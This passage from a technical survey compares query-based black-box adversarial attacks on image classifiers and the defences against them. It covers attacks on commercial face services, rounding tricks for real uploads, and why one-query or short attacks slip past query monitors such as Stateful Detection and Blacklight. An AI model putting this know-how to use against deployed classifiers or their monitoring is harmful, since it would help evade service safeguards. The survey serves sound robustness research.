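GFCS succeeded on 99.9% of images for VGG-16. It needed fewer queries than SimBA-ODS did with its original settings, mostly because it took longer steps. On VGG-16, increasing the step length from 0.2 to 2 saved 102 queries, and trying the surrogate's gradient first saved another 9. A new method can therefore appear far better than an old one mainly because it uses better settings.

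Lord and colleagues also tested a learned search space, which they built by collecting gradients at many sample images and computing the patterns that best summarise them. Searching along these patterns took fewer queries than changing single pixels or using the main patterns of variation in photographs. But it took no fewer queries than using a fixed set of wave patterns, and GFCS took far fewer than any of these methods.

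They conclude that the attack gains most from information about the particular image. This fits AutoZOOM's results on ImageNet, where a decoder trained on photographs improved little on plain resizing. The conclusion is weaker evidence against TREMBA, because TREMBA's encoder produces a starting point for each image and its nonlinear decoder gives different directions from each latent vector.

### The case for a generator

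Lord and colleagues did not test TREMBA, AutoZOOM or NAttack. They excluded TREMBA because it is designed for an L∞ bound, and they note that it needs a separate generator for each target class, while GFCS can use the same surrogate for any class. LeBA was the only attack in their comparison that learned from the target's responses before the test, and it has no generator.

The different bounds favour GFCS. A perturbation that changes every value by 0.03125 has an L2 norm of 0.03125·√d, just below the GFCS limit of √(0.001·d), or about 0.0316·√d. Every perturbation allowed for TREMBA at ε = 0.03125 is therefore also allowed for GFCS. GFCS can also make larger changes to fewer pixels, which TREMBA's bound rules out. The GFCS median of 6 queries on VGG-16 and the TREMBA mean of 88 on VGG19 do not show which attack would need fewer queries under the same conditions.

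Targeted attacks also offer some support for generators, because TREMBA saves the most queries there. Lord and colleagues found that GFCS clearly beat SimBA-ODS in targeted attacks, but they compared it with no other method. The surrogate's gradient alone was enough for fewer than half of the images, so GFCS relied more on random directions than in untargeted attacks. A generator trained for one class could be more useful in such cases.

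The closest test is Huang and Zhang's comparison of TREMBA and P-RGF, which used the same surrogates and L∞ bound for both. TREMBA's lead in targeted attacks ranged from 2.7-fold to 8.3-fold. Better settings for P-RGF might close part of this gap, since they reduced its median by a factor of 2.7 to 3.9 in tests by Lord and colleagues. Huang and Zhang tuned the learning rate of every attack but fixed the number of samples at 20. The settings could therefore explain the smaller leads, but the 8.3-fold lead on MobileNetV2 is harder to explain that way.

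In tests by Cai and colleagues, BASES needed fewer queries than TREMBA. BASES used no generator, but it did use 20 surrogates. A fair test would use the same surrogates, L∞ bound and amount of tuning for GFCS, BASES and TREMBA.

### What the benchmarks compare

Mahmood and Rathbun propose checking whether each paper's definition of success requires misclassification, sets a query limit, and bounds the perturbation. Success rates from two papers are comparable only if the answers match. For example, the reported success rates on Inception-v3 are 100% for ZO-ADMM and 92.2% for Square Attack, but they aren't comparable because ZO-ADMM's rate includes perturbations of any size, while Square Attack had to stay within an L2 norm of 5.

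The check is useful but does not cover whether the attacker has surrogate models, so TREMBA, which uses four, gets the same answers as Square Attack, which uses none. Mahmood and Rathbun also list TREMBA as having no query limit, although Huang and Zhang stopped each attack after 50,000 queries. The survey collects published figures without rerunning the attacks, so differences in code, test images and tuning remain. It covers TREMBA and Meta Attack but not AutoZOOM or NAttack, which also learn before attacking.

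Zheng and colleagues ran 16 score-based attacks themselves with shared code. For ImageNet, they used one image from each of the 1,000 classes. The learned methods were AdvFlow, CG-Attack and Yin and colleagues' meta-learned generator, MCG. MCG came first in both untargeted and targeted attacks, with P-RGF close behind. Square Attack was the best of the random searches.

These results suggest that surrogates matter more than learning. MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack reached high success rates with the fewest queries, and all four use surrogates, though P-RGF and BASES train no generator. AdvFlow, which learns but has no surrogate, succeeded on most images but needed many queries. Zheng and colleagues did not test AutoZOOM, NAttack or TREMBA, so the benchmark gives only indirect evidence about them.

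The benchmark is also not fully independent of its winner, because its corresponding author, Baoyuan Wu, helped develop both MCG and CG-Attack. P-RGF's close second place is more reassuring because another group developed that method, but Lord and colleagues showed that its results depend heavily on the settings.

The size of the bound can also change the ranking. At the smallest bound, 1/255, Zheng and colleagues report a 31% success rate for both MCG and Square Attack, although they state that the four leading surrogate-based attacks do better than the others at every bound. At the largest, 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack succeeded on all of them. Success rates distinguish the attacks best at intermediate bounds.

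A set of 1,000 images appears large enough for a stable ranking. Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets, each with one image per class, and the average results hardly changed. Query counts varied much more between individual images, and images far from the target model's decision boundary required many queries from every attack. If the standard deviation of the query counts roughly equals their mean, the standard error is 3% of the mean with 1,000 images and 14% with the 50 that Tu and colleagues used.

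The age of the target model also affects absolute query counts. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, two newer image classifiers, were generally harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 in the benchmark. Most published query counts for AutoZOOM, NAttack and TREMBA were measured on older networks, so they may understate how many queries are needed to attack a newer one.

Researchers have also tested most black-box attacks against weak defences, so Djilani and colleagues included stronger ones. Later work has not replaced the simple rival attacks. *Random Logit Scaling*, a 2026 paper proposing a defence, still describes Square Attack as very powerful and query-efficient.

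## What the attacker must already have

The attacks that need the fewest queries also require the attacker to start with the most. Between them, the learned attacks need the target's class scores, images like its training data, a surrogate model with the same classes, a way to deliver the perturbed pixels exactly, and a target that does not change during the attack.

Some learned attacks use only the predicted label, not the scores. *QEBA* (Li, Xu et al., 2020) and *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li et al., 2021) present two such attacks, the second called NonLinear-BA. The table also includes NP-Attack, from *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020), which samples adversarial images through a network pre-trained to reconstruct clean ones.

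| Attack | Class scores | Images like the training data | Surrogate with the same classes | Exact pixels | Target must stay the same for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM, resizing | yes | no | no | essential | one attack |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | yes | yes | no | essential | one attack |
| NAttack | yes | no | no | less important | one attack |
| TREMBA | yes | yes | yes | depends on the latent noise | one attack |
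| AdvFlow, NP-Attack | yes | yes | no | depends on the latent noise | one attack |
| CG-Attack | yes | yes | helpful, classes may differ | less important | one attack |
| MCG (meta-learned generator) | yes | yes | helpful, classes may differ | depends on the attack it starts | a series of attacks |
| Meta Attack | yes | helpful | several, classes may differ | essential | one attack |
| Moraffah and Liu's generator | optional | yes | no | less important | training and all later attacks |
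| QEBA, resizing | no | no | no | essential | one attack |
| NonLinear-BA | no | helpful | several, classes may differ | essential | one attack |

### When the target returns fewer scores

An untargeted attack needs only the model's two highest scores, because the margin compares those two while the model still classifies the image correctly. A targeted attack also needs the score of the target class, which usually ranks far down the list at first, as "grand piano" did for the bagel image in ZOO.

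Commercial services often return only the highest-ranked classes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). They point out that Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes and Google Cloud Vision chooses from tens of thousands of labels. Yet they found only one attack designed for a shortened list, a version of the NES attack.

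Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a target that returns only the top class and its probability. In targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat NES. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did even better at most query counts. Extra information cannot make the attacker's problem harder, so attacks designed for shortened lists of class probabilities must still be failing to use much of the information they receive.

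### Learned projections with labels only

QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJumpAttack, a label-only attack that works backwards. It starts from an image that the target already assigns to the chosen class t, such as a photograph of a fish, and gradually makes it look like the original photograph x₀, such as a cat. Each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current image with x₀ until it lies on the decision boundary of class t. A binary search finds this point.
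2. Draw B random directions u_b of length 1 and query the target with x + δu_b, where δ is a small step. Let s_b be 1 if the target answers t and −1 if it does not.
3. Move in the direction of g = (1/B) · Σ s_b u_b, which leads into the region of class t, and start again.

The second step works because the margin is zero on the boundary, so the label shows whether a small step raised or lowered the margin. The sum adds directions that lead towards class t and subtracts the others, so it tends to point along the gradient.

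The target model classifies every image the attack keeps as class t, so the success rate is 100% from the start and the queries only make the perturbation smaller. Results for these attacks therefore mean little without a limit on distortion.

HopSkipJumpAttack draws its directions from the space of all pixels, while QEBA draws them from a smaller subspace. A theorem in *QEBA* gives the expected cosine between g and the true gradient. With ρ again standing for the share of the gradient's squared length inside the subspace, and d′ for its dimension, the cosine for very small δ and perpendicular directions is

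c · √(ρB/d′)

where c is about 0.80 in large spaces. For an image of 224×224×3 = 150,528 values and B = 100, searching all the pixels gives a cosine of 0.02. Huichen Li and colleagues report that a subspace of 9,408 values, one-sixteenth of the total, can hold half of the gradient's length, so ρ is 25%. By the formula, the cosine doubles to 0.04. (The paper says about 0.06, which doesn't fit its own theorem.)

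The factor c is the only loss from seeing just labels in this step. With exact slopes along the same directions, the cosine would be √(ρB/d′), and an attacker who sees only labels can match it by making π/2 (about 1.6) times as many queries. Complete label-only attacks need far more queries than this factor implies, probably because they start from a different photograph and have to remove nearly all of it.

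QEBA has three versions. One enlarges a small noise image by interpolation, another combines low-frequency wave patterns, and the third learns its subspace from surrogate models. This third version averages the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers, then uses principal component analysis to extract the 9,408 directions that account for most of the variation. The surrogates need not share the target's training data.

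The table shows the share of 50 targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18 that reached a mean squared error of 0.001 per value, the same L2 bound as in the GFCS tests.

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA, interpolation | QEBA, wave patterns | QEBA, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

QEBA needs roughly half as many queries as HopSkipJumpAttack, which is consistent with a doubled cosine. Learning the subspace adds nothing, and the three versions differ by at most three images. Huichen Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradient samples were too few to find the best directions among 150,528. They describe the samples as part of the ImageNet validation set, which has only 50,000 images, so the number must be wrong or count something else. Lord and colleagues similarly found that learned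 patterns did no better than fixed waves in attacks that use scores.

### Autoencoders, VAEs and GANs as projections

NonLinear-BA replaces the subspace with a neural network f, which turns a random latent vector v into a direction f(v). Huichen Li and colleagues tested three kinds of network: the decoder of an ordinary autoencoder (AE), the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose latent vectors are trained to follow a simple distribution, and the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a discriminator. All three learn from the gradients of five surrogates, so their outputs resemble gradients, whereas AutoZOOM's autoencoder learns to produce photographs.

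The paper proves that for any linear projection there is a nonlinear one with a better guaranteed cosine. The proof is not a strong argument for neural networks, so the case for nonlinear projections rests on the experiments. The proof's first construction only shortens the step. It changes the queried image from x + δJu to x + δ(1 − αδ/2)Ju, where J is the matrix of the linear projection and α is a positive constant. An attacker could submit the same images by keeping the linear projection and slightly reducing δ. A second construction, in the appendix, bends the output towards the target's gradient, which the attacker does not know.

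Huichen Li and colleagues ran 50 targeted attacks on each of four datasets. The AE and VAE versions consistently beat HopSkipJumpAttack and often beat QEBA. The GAN version had both the best and the worst results. Against a classifier that decides whether a person's mouth is open, it reached a mean squared error of 0.0001 after a few hundred queries, while the other projections needed more than 1,000 and HopSkipJumpAttack more than 10,000. In one example, after about 490 queries, the error was 0.00011 with the GAN, 0.0012 with QEBA and 0.0087 with HopSkipJumpAttack.

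On targets with more complex gradients, the GAN version stopped improving after relatively few queries. Huichen Li and colleagues blame the instability of GAN training. The GAN may also have learned only some of the directions it needed, which would help at first but then leave the attack unable to make finer corrections.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* that such attacks have an optimal projection scale. In the formula above, a larger subspace raises both ρ and d′, so the cosine is highest at an intermediate size.

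### Images and classes from another source

Suya and colleagues sort attacks by how much the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data, and by whether the attacker has enough data to train useful models. They found no published attack for the case where the attacker has plenty of data but it overlaps only partially, or not at all. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Someone attacking a medical image classifier, for example, can easily obtain ImageNet but not the hospital's scans.

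An attacker with few images may still benefit from a downloaded surrogate whose training data overlaps with the target's. Because a surrogate carries information about its training data, Suya and colleagues classify attacks by that data, even if the attacker never sees it. They also note a lack of experiments on how much data these attacks need. Many published results, including those for AutoZOOM's autoencoder, which was trained on the attacked classes, cover only attackers with favourable data.

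The available tests suggest that learned attacks still work when their training data doesn't match the target's, but save fewer queries. CG-Attack's advantage over SignHunter nearly disappeared when its surrogates had learned none of the target's classes. Meta Attack lost little when moved from CIFAR-10 to tiny-ImageNet, but it fine-tunes its network during the attack, which makes it less dependent on earlier training.

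Huichen Li and colleagues tested NonLinear-BA on Face++'s commercial face-comparison service, which reports how likely it is that two photographs show the same person. They reduced this answer to "same" or "different" at a threshold of 50%, because the user of a finished product, such as a face login, sees only the decision. They had trained their projections on ImageNet, using classifiers that do not recognise people.

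On 40 pairs of faces, attacks using any of the projections got closer to the original photograph than HopSkipJumpAttack did with the same number of queries. One of the projections was simple interpolation, which isn't learned, so this result is little evidence that learning helps. The nonlinear projections made faster progress but ended with slightly larger perturbations. They were evidently still useful despite not being trained on faces, but a test with projections trained on faces would be needed to show how much the mismatch hurt them.

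### Surrogates unlike the target

TREMBA's main results come from surrogates that resemble their targets. All eight networks are standard pre-trained ImageNet classifiers, so they share a training set and the same 1,000 classes. The surrogates VGG16 and ResNet18 are smaller relatives of the targets VGG19 and ResNet34. Huang and Zhang also trained the generator on images from the same validation set as the test images.

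Having a surrogate from the target's architecture family seems to matter least. In untargeted attacks at ε = 0.03125, TREMBA needed 90% fewer queries than NES on VGG19 and 85% fewer on ResNet34, the two targets with a surrogate from the same family. It needed 86% fewer on DenseNet121 and 93% fewer on MobileNetV2, which had no such surrogate. However, all these networks are convolutional, built from small sliding filters.

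TREMBA's MNIST experiment comes closest to testing a larger change of architecture. Huang and Zhang trained the generator on a single convolutional network. TREMBA needed 76% fewer queries than NES against another network of the same design (1,064 versus 4,380), 75% fewer against a different convolutional network, and 60% fewer against a fully connected network, which has no sliding filters (470 versus 1,183). The attack still worked well on the fully connected network, but the generator helped less. MNIST is an easy dataset, so the generator's benefit could shrink more on photographs.

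Vision transformers are the most important case that these tests leave out. They divide an image into patches and compare them with one another, so they may rely on different patterns than the ones a generator learns from convolutional surrogates. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues included one transformer, ViT-B/16, but did not isolate the effect of mismatched surrogates. TREMBA's query counts should not be applied to transformers without a direct test.

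Using more surrogates reduces the risk of a poor match. Huang and Zhang repeated the targeted attacks with generators trained on two and three networks instead of four. TREMBA still beat the other methods, and it did better with each additional surrogate. Meta Attack also benefited from training on several classifiers.

Du and colleagues removed the need for white-box surrogates by training Meta Attack on gradients that ZOO had estimated from four black-box classifiers. The attacker instead needs classifiers that they can query a very large number of times. ZOO takes 1,568 queries to estimate the full gradient for an MNIST image, so 10,000 images would take nearly 16 million queries per classifier. An attacker could realistically send that many only to models they run themselves.

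### Pixels that change on the way

The attacks described so far treat pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per value, spaced 0.0039 apart on a 0-to-1 scale. Rounding to these levels hardly affects a finished perturbation of ε = 0.031, which spans eight levels, but it can erase the much smaller changes that many attacks use to estimate a gradient.

This problem can be severe for QEBA, whose offline tests set the step δ to the current distance from x₀ divided by the number of values in the image. At a mean squared error of 0.001, the distance is 12.3, so δ is 12.3/150,528, or 0.00008. Spreading this step over all the values changes each by about 0.0000002, nearly 20,000 times less than the gap between adjacent levels, so almost every query would contain the same image after rounding.

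For attacks on commercial services, Huichen Li and colleagues therefore round each image before sending it and estimate the gradient from the change that remains:

u′_b = (round(x + δu_b) − x) / δ

This ensures that the attack records the direction it actually tested. But it can't restore a change that rounding has erased, so the attacker must also use much larger steps. With this correction, QEBA produced smaller, smoother perturbations than HopSkipJumpAttack on Face++ and on Microsoft Azure's face detector. The published examples cover one pair of images per service. On Face++, HopSkipJumpAttack's image still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries.

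Rounding to 256 levels would affect other attacks to very different degrees. ZOO changes one value by 0.0001, which rounding would erase, and Meta Attack uses the same method for its fine-tuning. AutoZOOM spreads a step of 1/3,072 over its whole latent vector, so its changes would also be erased. The NES attack's noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, and rounding would cancel it in about 95% of the values if the current image already lay on the 256 levels. NAttack's noise changes a mid-grey value by about 0.05, or 13 levels, before clipping. For TREMBA and AdvFlow, the effect depends on how strongly the network amplifies the latent noise.

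Services may also resize or compress an uploaded image, which resembles two of the defences described earlier, random resizing and JPEG compression. NAttack coped with random resizing far better than NES did, and a learned starting point greatly helped CG-Attack against JPEG compression. An attack that compares large, structured changes should therefore cope better with such alterations than one that measures tiny differences.

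### A target that changes

All these attacks combine answers from many queries, so the model must stay the same throughout the attack. The longer an attack takes, the more likely the model is to be updated before it finishes. At one query per second, a targeted attack with AutoZOOM's mean of 13,525 queries takes almost four hours, while TREMBA's mean of 1,210 on MobileNetV2 takes about 20 minutes. Huichen Li and colleagues point out that many label-only attacks need 100,000 queries or more, which can take days under the rate limits of public services.

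A small update to the target model during an attack would probably not undo all the progress, because perturbations tend to transfer between similar models. An update does more harm to methods that reuse the target's outputs on later images. Moraffah and Liu's generator would need retraining with new queries. MCG's stored outputs would become outdated, although they contributed little to its reduction in queries. TREMBA's generator is not trained on the target's outputs, so the attacker can keep it and restart only the search.

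*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) treats regular retraining as a serious obstacle for attackers trying to fool programs that detect break-ins in network traffic. It criticises earlier studies of whether attacks are practical for ignoring that modern models change over time. Image classifiers may change less often, and many learned attacks are now short enough that they would finish between two updates. Targets that deliberately alter their answers or monitor queries are a harder problem for attackers than retraining.

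### Whether real attackers work this way

An attacker who meets all five conditions may still prefer a simpler method. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The team includes employees of Meta and the security company Norton.

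Apruzzese and colleagues present three case studies. One describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, so fooling a single classifier is not enough. Another examines 100 phishing pages that got past a working detector, and the third analyses a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. The lack of reports is limited evidence, because a successful attacker has no reason to report the attack and the victim may never notice it.

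*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It objects that academics carried out many of these attacks without malice, and that it is often unclear who else would want to carry them out. The objection applies to the tests on Google Cloud Vision, Imagga and Face++, which researchers ran to evaluate their own methods.

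A filter that blocks forbidden images gives an attacker a clearer motive, but the attacker still has little need for an invisible perturbation. They can crop the picture, blur it or cover part of it, as long as other people still recognise it. The bound ε makes attacks comparable, but it also excludes these easier edits. The bound matters most where a person also checks the image.

Query access is also disputed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't query an intrusion detector, and that the most practical attacks are blind changes that require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. This argument doesn't apply to commercial image services, which sell predictions to anyone with an account, but it does apply to classifiers that run inside a company, such as a filter whose decisions the sender never sees. An attacker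 can use only pure transfer against these classifiers.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that attackers can manage without gradients. They could try random changes, keep the best and repeat. This is the same search that gradients would guide, but with less information for choosing candidates. Square Attack uses this kind of search successfully on images. Attackers who don't use gradients can therefore still be a threat, but the paper assumes that they would run such a search and gives no evidence that they do.

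Both sides could agree to measure an attack's effort more realistically. Apruzzese and colleagues consider time more relevant than the number of queries. Suya and colleagues note that researchers usually compare transfer attacks at equal numbers of iterations, although under an equal time limit, faster attacks can run more iterations and succeed more often. In the targeted tests by Cai and colleagues, BASES used at most 3.0 queries on average and TREMBA at most 100. But BASES takes about 18 seconds to compute each query, or 54 seconds for three. A service that answers ten queries per second would process TREMBA's 100 in 10 seconds. An attacker with little time might therefore choose TREMBA if its generator were already trained.

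Suya and colleagues also object to comparisons in which a new attack has resources that its rivals lack. They overturned one paper's claim just by giving surrogates to a weaker rival from its comparison. TREMBA's comparison with P-RGF avoids this problem because both had the same four surrogates. AutoZOOM had none, so TREMBA's result against it shows the value of surrogates at least as much as that of the method.

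Developers can also use small perturbations to test their own models, whether or not real attackers use them. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* calls robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem on which progress has still been slow. It argues that the newer problems with language models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. On this view, a fixed bound and a query budget do not realistically describe criminal attacks, but they let researchers tell whether an attack or a defence has improved.

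## How a target can resist

A target can resist a query-based attack in three ways. Adversarial training leaves fewer effective perturbations for the attack to find. Adding random noise to the inputs, or altering the returned scores, makes the search hard to guide. Query monitoring detects the search, because an attack sends many versions of one image. A learned generator changes how well each defense works, mainly because its first query sometimes succeeds, so there is no search to disrupt or detect.

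### Adversarial training

Adversarial training removes some of the perturbations that would fool the model. Noise, altered scores and monitoring leave most of them in place but make them harder to find.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested several defences against Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image and a perturbation bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images that the model classified correctly before and after the attack. The last row is the paper's own defence.

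| Defence | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.1% | 77.1% | 9.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 67.4% | 66.3% | 51.1% |
| Random noise on inputs | 91.1% | 49.2% | 75.3% | 50.5% |
| Altered scores | 94.8% | 80.6% | 77.2% | 62.5% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 7.8 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 10.8 for ImageNet. Altering the scores did not lower accuracy and protected more images against Square Attack, which has to search for its perturbations. But altered scores do not stop an attacker who already has a working perturbation and only needs to submit it.

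Adversarial training also limits learned generators, because it leaves fewer perturbations for them to find. TREMBA's success rates on adversarially trained models were 43% and 50%. A learned generator can still find the remaining perturbations with fewer queries. AdvFlow, for example, needed about half as many queries as NAttack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models.

### Random noise on the inputs

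Most query-based attacks compare the losses of two similar images. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the model classifies it. Each loss is then computed on a slightly different image from the one the attacker sent.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker compares x with x + μu, where u is standard Gaussian noise and μ sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss difference is

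f(x + μu) − f(x) ≈ μ · (u·∇f)

Over random directions, this signal has a standard deviation of μ‖∇f‖. The defence adds νv₁ to one image and νv₂ to the other, where v₁ and v₂ are independent standard Gaussian noise and ν sets its size. This changes the difference by about

ν · (v₁ − v₂)·∇f

which has a standard deviation of √2·ν‖∇f‖. The length of the gradient cancels when one divides the two:

noise / signal = √2·ν/μ

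In one test, Qin and colleagues used ν = 0.02 against an attacker with μ = 0.001, so the noise was 28 times as large as the signal. At that ratio, the loss difference has the wrong sign in 49% of comparisons. The attacker can repeat a comparison and average the results, but the noise falls only with the square root of the number of repeats. Reducing it to the size of the signal would take 800 repeats, or 1,600 queries, for a single direction.

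With these values and a limit of 10,000 queries, the NES attack failed on 76% of ImageNet images. Repeating each query ten times and raising the limit to 100,000 lowered the failure rate only to 69%.

Larger steps help the attacker, up to a point. If the step μ is as large as the defence's noise ν, the ratio is 1.4 and only 30% of comparisons have the wrong sign. With both at 0.01, the NES attack on CIFAR-10 almost never failed. But large steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the NES attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

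Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work ignored this option and so overestimated how well small noise protects a target. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) had tested eight attacks and concluded that even small noise neutralises most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy.

When Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repeats for each attack, the noise protected fewer images. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, noise of 0.02 made NES fail on 24.5% of images and Square Attack on 10.1%, but neither attack failed without it. The noise also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74.9% to 73.0%. It worked best with adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to noise, so more can be added. With noise of 0.05, an adversarially trained model resisted Square Attack on 38.6% of images, up from 15.9%, but it classified only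 58% of ordinary images correctly.

Qin and colleagues left out attacks that use surrogates. The same calculation suggests that noise would hinder learned attacks less, for two reasons.

Some attacks compare images that differ a lot. NAttack's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.026 on mid-grey pixels after clipping. If the loss is roughly linear over that range, defence noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would reverse the loss ranking of two NAttack samples only about 21% of the time.

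A generator may also pick directions in which the loss changes quickly. On Inception-v3, a direction with a cosine of only 0.05 to the target's gradient captures as much of the gradient's squared length as 670 random directions, so a step along it changes the loss √670, or about 26, times as much as a random step of the same length. In the example with μ = 0.001, the noise would then be 1.1 times the signal instead of 28 times.

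The noise also affects a generator's first query, but a perturbation that pushes the image well past the decision boundary should usually still succeed. TREMBA uses a large κ to train its generator to produce such perturbations, at least for the surrogates.

### Scores that mislead the search

The defence that Sizhe Chen and colleagues propose is called AAA, after the title of their paper. It changes the scores after the model has classified the image and keeps the predicted class. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals and reverses the trend within each one. With their interval length of 6, a true margin between 0 and 6 becomes

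reported margin = 6 − true margin

If an attack lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attack discards a change that helped it. The reported value never differs from the true one by more than 6, so the scores remain roughly informative for ordinary users. AAA also adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy better, which reduced the average gap between the two on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 2.5%.

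A search over latent vectors uses the same margins as a search over pixels, so AAA should also mislead TREMBA and NAttack. A decoder might be an exception if its steps change the margin by more than one interval, because the reported margin still follows the true one over larger changes. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* tests neither point directly. It excludes attacks with pre-trained surrogates on the grounds that attackers could not realistically obtain the target's training data.

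The closest experiment in the paper uses QueryNet, an attack that trains three surrogates on the target's outputs. The table shows the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under QueryNet and under Square Attack.

| Attack | Defence | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 39.4% | 0.1% |
| Square Attack | AAA | 81.4% | 80.6% |
| QueryNet | none | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| QueryNet | AAA | 50.0% | 49.6% |

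QueryNet fooled the defended model on far more images than Square Attack did, but nearly all of the drop in accuracy came in the first 100 queries. The next 2,400 lowered it by only 0.4 points. This is consistent with AAA blocking the search but not the perturbations that transferred from the surrogates, although the experiment does not measure the two separately. Sizhe Chen and colleagues state that AAA does not stop transfer or label-only attacks, because it hardly changes the decision boundary.

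### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Monitoring defences keep a record of past queries and look for images that resemble one another too closely. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) propose a detector that keeps a separate record for each account. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers and is trained to give similar-looking images similar numbers, even after a small rotation or a change of brightness. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if users sent them in random order.

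In tests of the detector on targeted label-only attacks with ε = 0.05, the NES attack needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack, which works backwards from an image of the target class as HopSkipJumpAttack does, needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Both attacks succeeded on every image, but the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts per image.

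In both cases the detector raised an alarm about once every 51 queries. It cannot raise alarms more often, because it needs 50 earlier images for the comparison and clears the record after each alarm.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely so that tiny changes disappear, then slides a window along the image, usually 20 values wide for small images and 50 for ImageNet. At each position it computes a hash, a short code from which the input can't practically be recovered. The system keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags a query if more than 25 match those of a single earlier query. Every hash includes a secret random value so that attackers can't compute the fingerprints themselves.

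One similar earlier query is therefore enough to trigger an alarm. The table compares the two detectors on CIFAR-10. CombOpt is called ECO in the paper.

| Attack | Stateful Detection: queries to first alarm | Stateful Detection: queries flagged | Blacklight: queries to first alarm | Blacklight: queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 52 | 1.8% | 2 | 98.4% |
| NES, labels only | 52 | 1.3% | 2 | 98.4% |
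| CombOpt | 53 | 1.8% | 2 | 99.6% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 52 | 1.7% | 6 | 96.4% |
| Boundary Attack | 54 | 1.0% | 28 | 68.8% |

Stateful Detection and Blacklight both detected every attack. When the attacker continued from new accounts and the service rejected only the flagged queries, 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded against Stateful Detection, while none succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries. On ImageNet, Blacklight also detected every attack, after an average of 2 to 7 queries for most attacks and 48 for the Boundary Attack.

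Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1% on the test images. On a service with a million ordinary queries a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms. The true number could be higher, because test sets consist mostly of distinct photographs, whereas real users may send several frames of one video or edits of one picture. A looser threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate such a system can reach.

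*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks weakened several monitoring defences, including Stateful Detection and Blacklight.

### Short attacks and long latent searches

Monitoring needs at least two similar queries, so it cannot catch an attack that succeeds with one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say that their method cannot detect attacks computed entirely offline.

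In untargeted attacks on VGG19 at ε = 0.05, TREMBA's first query must have succeeded on at least 65% of images, so even a monitor that blocked every later query would have left the attacker with that success rate. On CIFAR-10, at least half of CG-Attack's successes took a single query.

Stateful Detection would also miss many attacks that need only a short search. If an account has sent no similar images before, an alarm takes at least 51 queries. TREMBA averaged 8 queries per attack on VGG19, so at most about one in six of those attacks reached 51.

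Blacklight is better suited to short attacks, and its developers tested it on hypothetical ones. First, they kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight detected 95% of the score-based NES attacks and all of the CombOpt attacks, but only 31% of the label-only NES attacks. They also considered a black-box attacker who knew the exact gradient and ran PGD with one query per step. These attacks needed only 3.1 queries on average, and Blacklight detected 81% of them.

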